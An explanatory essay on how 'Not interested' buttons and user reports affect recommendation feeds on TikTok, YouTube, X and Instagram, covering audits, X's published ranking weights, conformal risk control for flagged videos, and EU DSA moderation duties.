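Kaplan and colleagues copied TikTok accounts, which gave them nearly the comparison feed that an ordinary user lacks. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok about what an account had watched and skipped. They then altered the messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. TikTok's servers treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

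To check that the copying worked, the researchers made four copies of a cooking-focused account. They then fetched the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each account without watching or skipping any, since either would have changed the feed. The share of cooking videos did not differ significantly between the original and its copies, and all five feeds had many more cooking videos than the feeds of three accounts with no history. The copies' feeds were not identical, because TikTok's recommendations are partly random, but the copies had the same history. The researchers could then make one copy press a button and another skip.

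The full experiment had three phases of 200 videos each and covered cooking, fitness and sports betting.

1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest.
2. **Objecting.** The researchers made four copies of the account. Two skipped everything. The other two watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one "Not interested".
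3. **Watching again.** One account from each pair carried on as before, while its twin went back to watching every video on the topic.

In the first phase, feeds quickly adapted to each interest. Cooking and betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In comparison accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and betting and fitness made up 1.5% each.

Before running the later phases in full, the researchers ran a simpler test using only cooking videos. They made six copies of an account, two for each kind of behaviour. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed with no personalisation. Compared with watching, the button cut cooking's share of the feed by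 about 84% and skipping cut it by about half.

The accounts that used the button had also watched each cooking video before marking it. Watching was an implicit signal in the video's favour and pressing the button was an explicit signal against it, and the explicit signal easily outweighed the implicit one. At least for users who keep pressing the button, this is some evidence against the European Commission's provisional view that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of what users say they want. Skipping a video is a weaker signal against it than pressing the button, but it avoids the conflicting signal from watching.

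The researchers then ran the experiment 15 times, five for each topic. Marking videos worked better than skipping them in ten runs, with no significant difference in the other five. In the third phase, they counted the topic as returning if the account that had gone back to watching saw significantly more of it than its twin.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
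|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The button seems to give more lasting protection, but 15 runs is a small sample. If the topic were equally likely to return in both cases, a gap of 11 to 5 or larger would still come up about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, treating all runs as independent). The gap might also arise because an account that has almost emptied its feed of cooking videos gets few chances to watch one, so it can barely show renewed interest.

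The betting results are harder to explain. There may have been fewer betting videos for the system to bring back, because TikTok's rules limit gambling content and such videos are uncommon in an ordinary feed. But fitness videos were just as uncommon by the researchers' count, and they returned in four of five runs after skipping.

### Whether the return is disobedience

Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse" and worry that later behaviour can override what a user said. Their abstract describes what happens once accounts "cease to indicate disinterest", but the accounts also began watching every video on the topic to the end. A friend who heard someone complain about cooking videos and then saw her watch a dozen of them to the end would think she had changed her mind.

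That conclusion seems right for cooking. People's tastes change, and a system that enforces a year-old button press after someone's interests have changed serves her badly. Undoing old feedback takes a lot of work, and most people will not remember what they once rejected.

Betting is different, because some people who mark betting videos "Not interested" are very interested in them and are trying to stop. The same could be true of the woman with the weight-loss videos. If she marks them for a week and then watches three to the end on a bad evening, those three views are what she wanted protection from. In that case, she pressed the button to set a rule for herself in advance, like the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, and it is a mistake to treat that as one more piece of evidence about her taste.

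Her button press and later views can't show which kind of user she is. "Not interested" has no field for how long the request should last or whether later viewing should cancel it. After she watches a few videos on a rejected topic to the end, the app could remind her that she had turned them down and ask whether to keep them away or let them back. This would interrupt her, though only rarely, and she would decide while she was thinking about it. People trying to quit betting would probably want a stricter option without the question.

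A feed would clearly be disobeying the button if it brought a topic back without any new sign of interest from the user. The third phase didn't test for this, since each account either kept objecting or watched everything on the topic. It lacked an account that pressed "Not interested" for 200 videos and then treated the topic like any other, skipping most of the videos and finishing a few. Researchers could also vary the share of topic videos that the account watches, from none to all, to find how much viewing cancels a given number of presses. If a single view were enough, the button would be nearly useless for anyone with ordinary self-control.

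Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube in ordinary ways and saw rejected topics again. But the analysis doesn't separate volunteers who had resumed watching a topic from those who hadn't, so it can't show which unwanted videos were due to YouTube alone and which were due partly to the volunteers' own viewing.

### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The tests by Mozilla and by Liu and colleagues had overlapping subjects and ran close together in time, so a change to YouTube between them is unlikely to explain the gap in their results. The tests differed in at least four other ways.

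The most obvious difference is persistence. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each on average, on whatever subjects annoyed them, while Liu and colleagues' accounts had up to 40 chances to press the same button about the same topic. If each press removed 11% of what remained of a topic, 18 presses would leave 0.89¹⁸ of it, or about 12%, which is a fall of 88%. Nobody has shown that presses compound in this way, and Mozilla's 11% is not strictly the effect of a single press, because some participants will have rejected several similar videos. But the calculation shows that the same button, working the same way, could produce both results.

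The results for the other buttons fit this explanation quite well. "Don't recommend channel" should take full effect at once, so repeating it on one topic should help less, and its results in the two audits are close, at 43% and 49%. "Not interested" is a hint from which the system has to generalise, so twenty presses should be more informative than one. But neither team varied the number of presses, so persistence is untested as an explanation. On TikTok, topic videos became rarer as the accounts kept objecting, but they also became rarer for accounts that only skipped.

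The audits also measured outcomes differently. Mozilla checked whether a recommendation resembled a particular rejected video, while Liu and colleagues checked whether it came from a channel on the topic. It is hard to say which measure should make the buttons look more effective. Mozilla's results did not change meaningfully when it averaged them by rejected video or by participant instead of over all pairs. No one has applied either team's measure to the other's recommendations.

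The choice of comparison doesn't explain the gap. Mozilla compared people who had sent a signal with people who had not, whereas the 88% compares the same accounts before and after. Liu and colleagues' results can also be compared Mozilla's way. At the end, topic videos averaged 3.5% of the homepage for accounts that had pressed "Not interested", 90% less than the 34% for accounts that had only refreshed it.

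Of the four, only the page researchers look at has been tested directly. Mozilla's figure covers the homepage and the list beside a video together, while the 88% is for the homepage alone. Both teams compared the two places and found more effect on the homepage. Mozilla's explanation is that beside a video, YouTube can use what the viewer is watching, so it relies less on her earlier feedback. Liu and colleagues' 9% fall beside a video is close to Mozilla's 11%, but this may be a coincidence, since the 9% was not statistically significant. The page cannot explain the whole gap, because Mozilla describes its own difference between the two places as slight. Its participants' homepages must therefore also have improved far less than the sock puppets' did.

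The remaining explanation is the difference between **real and artificial histories**. The sock puppets began with little besides 40 videos on one topic, so 40 objections could plausibly outweigh all the data the system had on them. Someone who has used YouTube for ten years has subscriptions, thousands of views and several overlapping interests, and five objections add little to that record. She may also keep watching similar videos. The TikTok audit supports this last part of the explanation, since it shows that renewed watching can bring a topic back. But nobody has tested the same series of button presses on accounts with short and long histories, so the effect of a long history is a guess.

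The number of times people pressed the button and the length of their viewing history probably explain most of the gap, and the page on which recommendations were measured explains some of it. To separate these effects, researchers could recruit volunteers with an extension like Mozilla's and randomly vary how many similar videos it marked "Not interested" on their behalf, say one, five or 20. They could then compare the results on the homepage and in the list beside a video, and for accounts with long histories and new accounts. If 20 presses removed most videos on a topic for new accounts but not for old ones, viewing history would be the obstacle.

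The 88% figure is roughly what the button can do for someone who uses it relentlessly on a homepage and watches nothing on the topic, while the 11% figure is what it did for people who pressed it when they felt like it. Usage logs suggest that most people press it even less than Mozilla's volunteers, who cared enough about their recommendations to install an extension, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, "Not interested" was a real option on YouTube in 2022 and in the TikTok test because pressing it could make a relevant difference, though it was a weak option for a casual user.

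### Newer audits, Instagram and resets

All of this evidence will go out of date. Mozilla tested YouTube as it was in 2022, as did Liu and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues warn that TikTok may change how much weight it gives negative feedback. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) argues that audits of the platform reproduce poorly and that their findings stay valid only briefly. It also notes that software accounts usually behave artificially and lack the variety of real users.

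A more recent audit simulates users more realistically but doesn't test the buttons. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026, for 10 or 16 days each. They used a language model to predict, from each video's description and audio transcript, whether it would interest the account's imaginary owner. If so, the account watched the full video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, it skipped the video. TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly for cooking than for vaccines, climate change or the flat earth, though personalisation was also strong for American politics.

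If TikTok already steers people away from vaccine videos, the number of those videos will fall after an auditor presses "Not interested", but some of that fall would have happened anyway. Without comparison accounts, the auditor would credit the button with all of it. The result also suggests that a button tested on cooking videos may behave differently on a political topic.

There is less evidence on Instagram. None of the three button audits covers Instagram's "Not Interested", snooze or reset, or TikTok's refresh. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2024 bachelor's thesis that compares filter bubbles on Instagram Reels and TikTok, so *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* was too strong on Instagram when it stated in 2025 that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. Pecher and colleagues describe a large study of Shorts. But both studies are about which videos the feeds favour.

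The closest thing to a test of a reset also comes from Liu and colleagues. After watching 40 videos, some of their accounts deleted a video from the watch history 40 times, which should have left it nearly empty. Alt-right and political left videos then disappeared from the homepages of accounts assigned to those topics, and political right videos fell to 4%. Antitheism videos fell only from 32% to 24%, a change that was not statistically significant. Accounts assigned to that topic had averaged 11% before watching anything. With so few recommendations, this could be chance, or the system may have kept something that deleting the history did not remove.

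Researchers could properly test a reset by using copied accounts. They could build up an interest in a topic on one account, copy the account twice, reset one copy and leave the other alone, with a brand-new account for comparison. If the reset copy's feed looked like the new account's, the reset would have worked at first. They could then have all three accounts watch a single video on the old topic. If the topic came back faster for the reset copy than for the new account, the platform would still be using something from before the reset.

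## What ranking systems can learn from rare complaints

The audits measured what a button does for the account that presses it. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an unofficial guide, Twitter's 2023 code contained a rule that changed only the feed of the user who objected to an author. The software multiplied the scores of all that author's posts in the feed by 0.2, then gradually raised the multiplier back to 1 over 140 days.

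The user's click could affect other people's feeds only as training data, by changing what the models predict for similar posts and similar people. If users supervise a recommender system together, they do it through these predictions and the weights the company assigns to them.

### What a predicted complaint weighs

Twitter published its weights in 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, another unofficial guide. Negative feedback had −74 and a report −369, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* records. Leaving out the other terms, the formula was:

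score = 0.5 × P(like) − 74 × P(negative feedback) − 369 × P(report)

Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one user, a joke about a politician and a photograph of a harbour. The probabilities here are invented.

| Response | Weight | Joke: probability | Joke: points | Harbour: probability | Harbour: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 6% | 0.0300 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.0370 | 0.02% | −0.0148 |
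| Report | −369 | 0.005% | −0.0185 | 0.001% | −0.0037 |
| Total | | | −0.0055 | | 0.0115 |

The user is more likely to like the joke, but the system ranks the harbour above it. At these weights, a 1 in 74,000 chance of a report cancels a 1% chance of a like.

However, the full formula had 15 terms, and replies could easily outweigh these three. If the joke also has a 1% chance of a reply and the harbour a 0.5% chance, the joke leads by 0.13 to 0.08. Some of those replies may come from people who are furious about the joke. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the system's reply prediction had been the largest source of rage bait. People who argued with a post, the most natural way to object, were therefore teaching the system to show more posts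 like it.

Bier was responding to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports that the study found X's feed put engagement above all else. Bier said that X had since given extra weight to predicted replies between friends and that rage bait had fallen sharply. Engadget's writer had not noticed any such improvement in their own feed.

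### What X's later releases disclose

Arvind Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter had to publish its 2023 weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. Twitter did not release the trained models or the data, so nobody outside the company could check how a complaint changed a prediction.

X published new code in January 2026, but researchers found it of little use for understanding how the platform worked, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In May, X released another version and announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" (quoted in helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*). It may have removed the 140-day rule at the same time. X published the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее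 лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

The August figures below come from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), and the figures for a later release come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Both are unofficial readings of the files, and Mick reads the code with the help of an AI model, but they agree on the August weight for "Not interested".

| Predicted response | 2023 | August 2026 | Later release |
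|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | no separate weight | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | no separate weight | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

These numbers don't reliably measure how much X cares about complaints, because the change in a weight depends on what it is compared with. "Not interested" seems to have gained weight since August, but likes gained more in proportion, so a predicted "Not interested" now cancels about 79 equally probable likes instead of 86. It has gained relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20.

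JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code behind the August figures, explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the reports or likes a post has already received. Many users on X were therefore wrong to conclude from those figures that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). According to a comment in the code, the weights account for how common each response is, so rare responses need large weights to have any effect.

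The usage log from VK, the Russian social network, gives a rough idea of how much of X's weight on "Not interested" only makes up for the rarity of complaints. VK users liked one video in 35 and disliked one in 3,400. If X's predictions had the same averages, likes would add about 0.014 to a typical score and "Not interested" would subtract about 0.013, so the two would have roughly equal influence even though the weight on "Not interested" is 86 times as large. VK's dislike is a different button on a different service, so the match is partly luck, but judging a weight's influence requires knowing the rate it multiplies.

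The August release also leaves out the systems that use Grok, the AI model built by X's sister company, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports X's explanation that publishing these systems would help people evade them. JOPR points out that reports might affect training or moderation outside the published formula. X is also testing a page where some authors can see which labels limit their posts, but users who press "Not interested" have no equivalent page showing what their click changed.

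### How many complaints a model needs

A big platform collects a great many complaints in total, but they are spread over so many videos that each one gets very few.

At average rates, a new video that VK has shown 10,000 times would have about 286 likes and three dislikes. A video that people dislike twice as often would have about six dislikes. If clicks are independent, roughly one average video in 13 would reach six by chance, so VK could not yet tell the two apart. To estimate an average video's dislike rate to within about 10%, VK would need around 100 dislikes and therefore 340,000 showings, by which point that many people may have seen something they did not want.

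Because complaints are rare, models pool data from similar videos. They can use complaints about earlier dieting videos to predict complaints about a new one, provided that it shares what people objected to. Otherwise, a model may wrongly predict complaints about a doctor's careful video on weight loss because people complained about crash diets.

De Toni and colleagues tested whether learning from complaints improved the models. They compared four ways of scoring videos in a part of the Kuaishou log with 5,657 users and more than 3 million interactions. Two of the models learned from both flags and positive responses, and the other two ignored flags. When the researchers filtered each model's recommendations to reach the same reduction in flagged videos, the models that had learned from flags needed more replacements, so the extra information seems to have made them worse.

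The researchers' explanation is that there were too few flags to learn from. That is plausible, although the four models also differ in design. A company with the complete records of 300 million users would also have far more flags. At the least, adding complaints to the training data doesn't guarantee that the system will use them well.

### Whose complaints count

A small minority also produces most of the complaints. About 15% of the Kuaishou users who flagged anything, or about 4% of all users in the log, flagged at least 3 in every 1,000 videos. They would have produced nearly 60% of the flags if everyone who flagged anything had watched the same number of videos and each band of users had flagged at the middle of its range (or at its minimum of 1%, for the top band).

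There is no evidence that people who report often dislike the same things as everyone else. Someone who flags ten videos a day may be unusually sensitive or conscientious, or may be campaigning against a group of creators. If a platform applied one pooled complaint rate to all its users, the tastes of frequent reporters would govern everyone's feed.

Personal predictions reduce this problem but create another, because the formula then protects people according to how likely they are to complain rather than how much they mind. Suppose two women dislike gruesome accident videos equally, but one presses "Not interested" on 1 in 300 of them and the other on only 1 in 100,000. With the August weight of −43.2, accurate predictions lower such a video's score by 0.144 in the first woman's feed and by 0.0004 in the second's. If each has a 5% chance of liking the video, which adds 0.025, it drops in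 the first woman's feed but not in the second's.

A real model won't separate the two women so cleanly. Because it has so few clicks to learn from, it will probably predict that the second woman shares some of the first one's objections, and she benefits from this error. Collective supervision works in this system to the extent that the model fails to distinguish people who complain from people who keep quiet, so more accurate models could weaken it.

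### What silence means

To train a model that predicts clicks on "Not interested", engineers typically label each showing with a 1 if the user pressed the button and a 0 if she did not. The zeros include videos she enjoyed, videos she barely noticed, and videos she hated after she had given up on the button. If people press only when they object, the model is estimating the product of two probabilities:

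P(press) = P(object) × P(press, given that she objects)

If a viewer objects to 5% of the videos she watches and presses the button for 2% of those, she presses it for 0.1% of all the videos she watches. Someone who objects to one video in 1,000 and always presses the button has the same rate, so clicks alone don't show whether a viewer is miserable or contented.

The second factor also depends on the app's design. In Ofcom's trial, participants with a visible flag and a prompt reported the same videos far more often than those who had to open a menu to report. If a platform moved its button into a menu, reports would fall. Its predictions of complaints would gradually fall too, reducing the penalty on the videos concerned, even though users objected to them as much as before. Engineers who noticed the change could choose to raise the weight to compensate.

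Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, asked 15 people in China about the problems they had with "Not interested". Thirteen found its options too vague and feared losing content they might like. Eleven worried that something they wanted to hide for a while would disappear for good. Twelve were unhappy that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. One participant enjoyed horror during the day but found it awful at night. A single click can't express that preference, so this participant would be right not to press "Not interested".

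Users who are unsure whether a button works can give up on it. On X, according to JOPR, refreshing the feed within three minutes can reuse earlier scores. A user who presses "Not interested" and refreshes to see whether it worked may therefore find mostly the same posts, conclude that the button is useless, and stop pressing it. In the training data, she would look like someone whose complaints had been dealt with.

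### What watch time misses

In the Kuaishou log, watch time doesn't seem to contain the same information as complaints, although companies have good reason to look for it there, since complaints are rare and every video has watch time data. De Toni and colleagues compared flagged and unflagged videos and found that the share of each video people watched had the same distribution. Both groups had a peak near zero, for videos people skipped, and another near 100%, for videos they watched to the end.

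If the two distributions are the same, then by Bayes' rule a user is equally likely to flag a video whatever share of it she watched, whether she finished it or left after a second. This signal would therefore not lead a system trained only to increase the share watched to avoid or favour flagged videos. The finding contradicts the view that people must want the feed they watch, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that watch time selects what they object to.

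De Toni and colleagues base this comparison on plots that pool all users' data, which could hide differences within each person's viewing, such as a user watching less of the videos she flags than of her other videos. Flagging also took several taps, so if a short video kept playing while the menu was open, its watch time included some of the time spent flagging it.

The researchers also suggest that very short views could be an early sign of unwanted content. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that short views were no more common among flagged videos than among others. The suggestion could still be right if people skip most unwanted videos without flagging them, but the flagging data cannot confirm this.

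X's ranking has been moving towards watch time. In 2023, Narayanan approved of the fact that Twitter's formula seemed to leave out how long a user would linger on a post, because people stare at things they would never endorse. By August 2026, the formula gave 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing. Taken at face value, eleven more seconds of predicted viewing would outweigh a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user chooses "Not interested". In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that new models predict viewing time and favour posts that people read to the end.

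### Getting more from each complaint

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to combine rare complaints with common signals and tested it on Twitter. They treated a post's value to the reader as a hidden quantity that likes, replies and other responses reflect imperfectly. They assumed that a reader who pressed Twitter's "See less often" button did not value the post, which tied the hidden quantity to something observable. Their statistical model could then estimate what the other responses implied about value.

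This approach handles users who don't press "See less often" well, because pressing it is strong evidence of low value, while not pressing it is only weak evidence of anything. It works less well if the few who do press it like and reply in unusual ways, because the model will then misjudge what everyone else's likes and replies mean.

In a 2023 paper on YouTube, *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Google researchers changed how models are trained for retrieval, the stage that picks candidates for ranking. These models usually learn only to give a high probability to items that users responded to well. The researchers added a term that also rewarded the model for giving a low probability to items that users had rejected. They reported good results from live experiments. In simulations that compared a user who rejected an item with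 one who didn't, the changed model responded more strongly to the rejection. This improves user control, but it doesn't show how far one user's rejections change the recommendations of people who never press anything.

Liu, Shao and colleagues built DiscomfortFilter, a tool that uses a language model to talk with users about what bothers them and turn their answers into plain-language rules, which they can edit or switch off. It checks each recommendation against the rules before the user sees it, and records what it removed and why. Twenty-four people used it for a week on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and found that it helped them express and filter what they did not want. The horror fan could have written a rule for the evenings. But the tool filters the platform's recommendations without sending the rules back, so the platform doesn't get the detail that would make complaints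 more useful for everyone.

### A guarantee about flagged videos

De Toni and colleagues' own remedy sets a limit on how many flagged videos a list may contain. It uses conformal risk control, a statistical technique for choosing a cut-off from past data, and works with any ranking model that a company has already trained. It has three parts:

- **The risk** of a list is the share of its videos that the user flags. One flagged video in a list of 20 is a risk of 5%.
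- **The threshold**, λ, is a minimum score. The software drops any video that scores below it.
- **The guarantee** is that the expected risk of a new list will be no higher than a chosen level, α.

To find the threshold, the software takes n past cases for which it knows the flags and calculates the average risk, R̂(λ), that each possible threshold would have produced. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

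n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible outcome in the new case. If a user accepts a risk of 1% and the software has 999 past cases, the average risk across those cases has to be about 0.9% or less. If thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would have given 1.4%, 0.8% and 0.3%, the software picks 0.4. Rarity also makes this harder. A guarantee of 0.1%, which is closer to how often people flag, is possible with 999 cases only if none of them contains a flag.

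The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones and the risk never increases as the threshold rises. The flagged share can break the second condition, because dropping an inoffensive video can raise it, for example from 1 in 20 to 1 in 19. The paper gives a standard correction for this. In tests on the Kuaishou log, the method met its targets with all four scoring models.

Dropping videos leaves shorter lists, and in some cases only an empty list would meet the target. The researchers therefore filled the gaps with videos the user had seen before and not flagged. At first this broke the guarantee, because people flagged some of the repeats. The researchers restored it by repeating only videos the user had watched for at least some time. Replacing videos harmed ranking quality less than removing them, though both methods left out new videos that users might have wanted.

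The guarantee covers only flagged videos. Suppose 100 people each receive a list of 20 videos, and 100 of the 2,000 videos are unwanted. If people flag 2% of the videos they don't want, they flag two, and the measured risk is 0.1%. The lists then meet a target of 0.1% even though 5% of the videos are unwanted. If everyone stopped trusting the button and no longer used it, the measured risk would fall to zero and the guarantee would hold for any list. To extend the guarantee to all unwanted videos, the company would have to know what share of them people flag.

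It is also a guarantee about the average user. De Toni and colleagues used one threshold for everybody and found that people who flagged a lot influenced it disproportionately, so the filter removed more than it needed to from the feeds of people who rarely flagged. In the two women's case, by contrast, a personal prediction gave the quieter woman too little protection. The researchers suggest a separate threshold for each user with enough data, but users who rarely flag don't have enough.

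Still, a user or a regulator can check the method's guarantee that "at most 1% of what we show will be flagged", whereas nobody can check X's weight of −43.2 against anything. Requiring platforms to meet such a guarantee would be reasonable, as long as nobody mistook it for a limit on harm.

### Avoiding reports without avoiding harm

Critics object that penalizing posts for predicted reports teaches a recommender system to avoid reports. The system can do that by recommending fewer harmful posts, or by recommending harmful posts to people who won't report them.

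The formula can produce the second result without anyone intending it. For example, wary viewers might have a 1% chance of reporting a post that advertises a fraudulent investment, and trusting viewers a 0.01% chance. With a report weight of −234, the penalty is 2.34 points for wary viewers and 0.023 for trusting ones. If both groups have a 10% chance of liking the post, which adds 0.05 points, its score is far below zero for wary viewers and slightly above zero for trusting ones, who might send money. The post would also attract fewer reports than if X had shown it to everyone, because the ranking had removed the people most likely to report it from its audience. Moderators who rely on reports would hear about it later, or not at all.

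This argument is weaker for matters of taste. If a system learns to avoid "Not interested" by showing cooking videos only to people who don't mind them, it is working as intended. The problem arises with harms that viewers don't recognise or that fall on somebody else. The people who would report the content are then not the people it harms, so the system can reduce reports by showing it only to viewers who won't report it, while the harm continues.

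People who write posts can also adapt. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem designed to extract replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a labelled post gets no credit for the replies it is expected to receive, though Mick could not confirm that this was already in force. People writing such posts had presumably learned what the ranking rewarded, and they could also learn to stop just short of what makes people report. In the case of replies, the correction came from employees who saw that a number no longer measured what they wanted and changed the system.

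The published weights cannot show whether X's ranking steers harmful posts towards people who don't report, because they don't include who saw what. De Toni and colleagues' tests can't show this for their method either, because the tests replayed a fixed log in which flags were the only measure of harm. A platform could find out by raising the weight on reports for a random group of users and having trained reviewers judge a random sample of the posts that group sees, reported or not. If reports fell by half and the reviewers found as much harm as before, the system would have learned to avoid complaints. The reviewers should also compare the feeds of people who often report with those of people who never do, because the average across both groups could stay the same while harm moved from the first to the second.

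## What happens after a user reports an item

Apart from any effect on ranking, a report sends the item to the platform's moderators. In the EU, the DSA sets out much of what the platform must do next. Suppose the woman with the weight-loss video lives in the EU and reports it to TikTok.

### From the menu to a decision

The user first chooses a category, which companies can use to decide how urgent the report is. According to Crawford and Gillespie's essay on report buttons, *What is a flag for?* (2014), YouTube viewed reports of sexual content involving minors immediately, while a report about drug abuse might wait behind one about graphic nudity.

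The category also affects what the platform must do for her. Article 16 of the DSA requires the platform to provide an easily accessible electronic form for reports of illegal content, which it calls notices. She can use the form to explain why she thinks the video is illegal, give its exact location and her name and email address, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. (She can report child sexual abuse material without giving her name.) If she leaves contact details, the platform must confirm receipt of the notice. A report that the video merely breaks TikTok's own rules is not a notice, and few dieting videos are illegal.

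Software can then sort the reports and decide some of them on its own. The DSA allows this as long as the platform handles notices promptly, carefully and objectively, and tells the sender that it used automation. Any human reviewer is usually an employee or contractor, who can remove the video, leave it up or pass it on. In Crawford and Gillespie's account, doubtful cases went to a policy team, which could keep an item no matter how many people had reported it. For example, YouTube kept footage of an Iranian woman shot during street protests in 2009. The footage broke the rules on violence, but YouTube considered it newsworthy.

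### Answers and appeals

After deciding on a notice, the platform must tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. If it removes or demotes the video, Article 17 requires it to tell the person who posted it which law or rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and whether it was acting on a notice. Under Article 20, the poster and the sender of the notice have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not decide these complaints using software alone.

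The law therefore guarantees human involvement only on appeal. If nobody complains, it is possible that no employee will ever look at the video.

Many platforms fail to tell users who report an item what they decided. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits, and the accounting firm KPMG compared the audit reports for 2024/2025. The duty to inform users of these decisions received more negative opinions than any other. Auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of the reports and a positive opinion with comments in another 19%.

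What users see also varies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts YouTube, which only thanks people for a report, with Facebook, which has a Support Inbox where they can track it. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who report content, argues that companies often design report buttons without adequately considering the people who rely on them. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from how writers and journalists describe reporting harassment. Someone who hears nothing back can't tell whether moderators rejected her report, agreed with it or never saw it, so she can't learn to write a better one.

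### What moderators decide

Moderators decide whether an item breaks a rule. The notice described in Article 16 has no place for how the sender came across the item, how many similar ones they had seen, or why the system chose it for them. The explanation sent to the poster is also about the item. Moderators can therefore handle a report correctly without changing the recommender system.

*Child Cruelty by Design* (Children's Advocacy Institute, 2025) recounts an extreme example that a college professor described in *WIRED* in 2022. She reported a Facebook group that openly sought sexual contact with children. Facebook sent an automated reply saying that the group did not violate any "specific community standards", then recommended more such groups to her. Viewing the group was probably enough to produce the recommendations, but reporting it did not prevent them.

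Crawford and Gillespie call reports "a thin form of communication". Even with a long list of categories, users can say little about how strongly they object. They cannot say that an item is troubling but worth keeping, or that they disagree with the rule itself. They also cannot say that one such video would have been fine but that they were shown too many.

Sometimes a user's complaint is about how many similar items they see. A teenager might see 200 videos a day, including 40 about losing weight that show calorie counts, gym routines and before-and-after pictures. Each is lawful, follows the platform's rules and would do her no harm on its own, but together they are making her ill. She reports all 40, the moderators correctly decide that none of them breaks a rule, and she sees 40 more the next day.

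Removing one of the videos would hardly help her, since 39 out of 199 is still almost 20%. Removing all of them would take harmless videos away from everybody else. She needs a limit on how many of them the system shows her, say 10 a day, but moderators reviewing a video don't set such limits. A more useful report form would have an option for "I keep being shown this" and attach a list of her recent recommendations. The report would go to someone who could change what the system recommends to her and check whether other users have the same problem.

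Pressing "Not interested" might reduce the number of such videos in her feed, but unlike a report, it gives nobody at the company a case to investigate. On Instagram, it may not even reduce them. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by child-safety campaigners, using the button did not significantly alter the type of content that Instagram recommended to test accounts. But the campaigners did not measure how often harmful content appeared, so this is weaker evidence than the audits of YouTube and TikTok.

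Harm through repetition is a real concern. Molly Russell, a British girl who died in 2017 aged 14, had engaged with more than 2,000 harmful posts on Instagram in her last six months, about 11 a day. A coroner found that such content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Fairplay also cites a 2025 test in which the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after her, opened an account posing as a 15-year-old girl. The foundation judged that 97% of the Reels recommended to the account contained content likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. Meta disputes the test's method. Some of the individual posts in both cases may have broken rules, so better moderation could have solved part of the problem, but not all of it.

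### TikTok's figures

The DSA also requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Maynard, whose online dashboard compares the reports of 33 services, explains that the term "notices" in these reports covers only submissions about allegedly illegal content. Platforms separately count what they remove on their own initiative.

TikTok has published more detail on hate speech under a related EU code of conduct. Social Media Today and Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal* report those figures. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* covers all moderation over the same six months.

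| TikTok in the EU, July–December 2025 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User reports of illegal hate speech | 56,549, about 30,128 items | Social Media Today |
| Share of user-flagged content reviewed within 24 hours | 88.7% | Social Media Today |
| Median response time | 3.05 hours | Global Dating Insights |
| Share of hate-speech removals made before any user report | 96.3% | Global Dating Insights |
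| Removals of all kinds | about 112 million | Mobile Marketing Reads |
| Share of violating content that software handled without prior human review | 93.8% | Mobile Marketing Reads |
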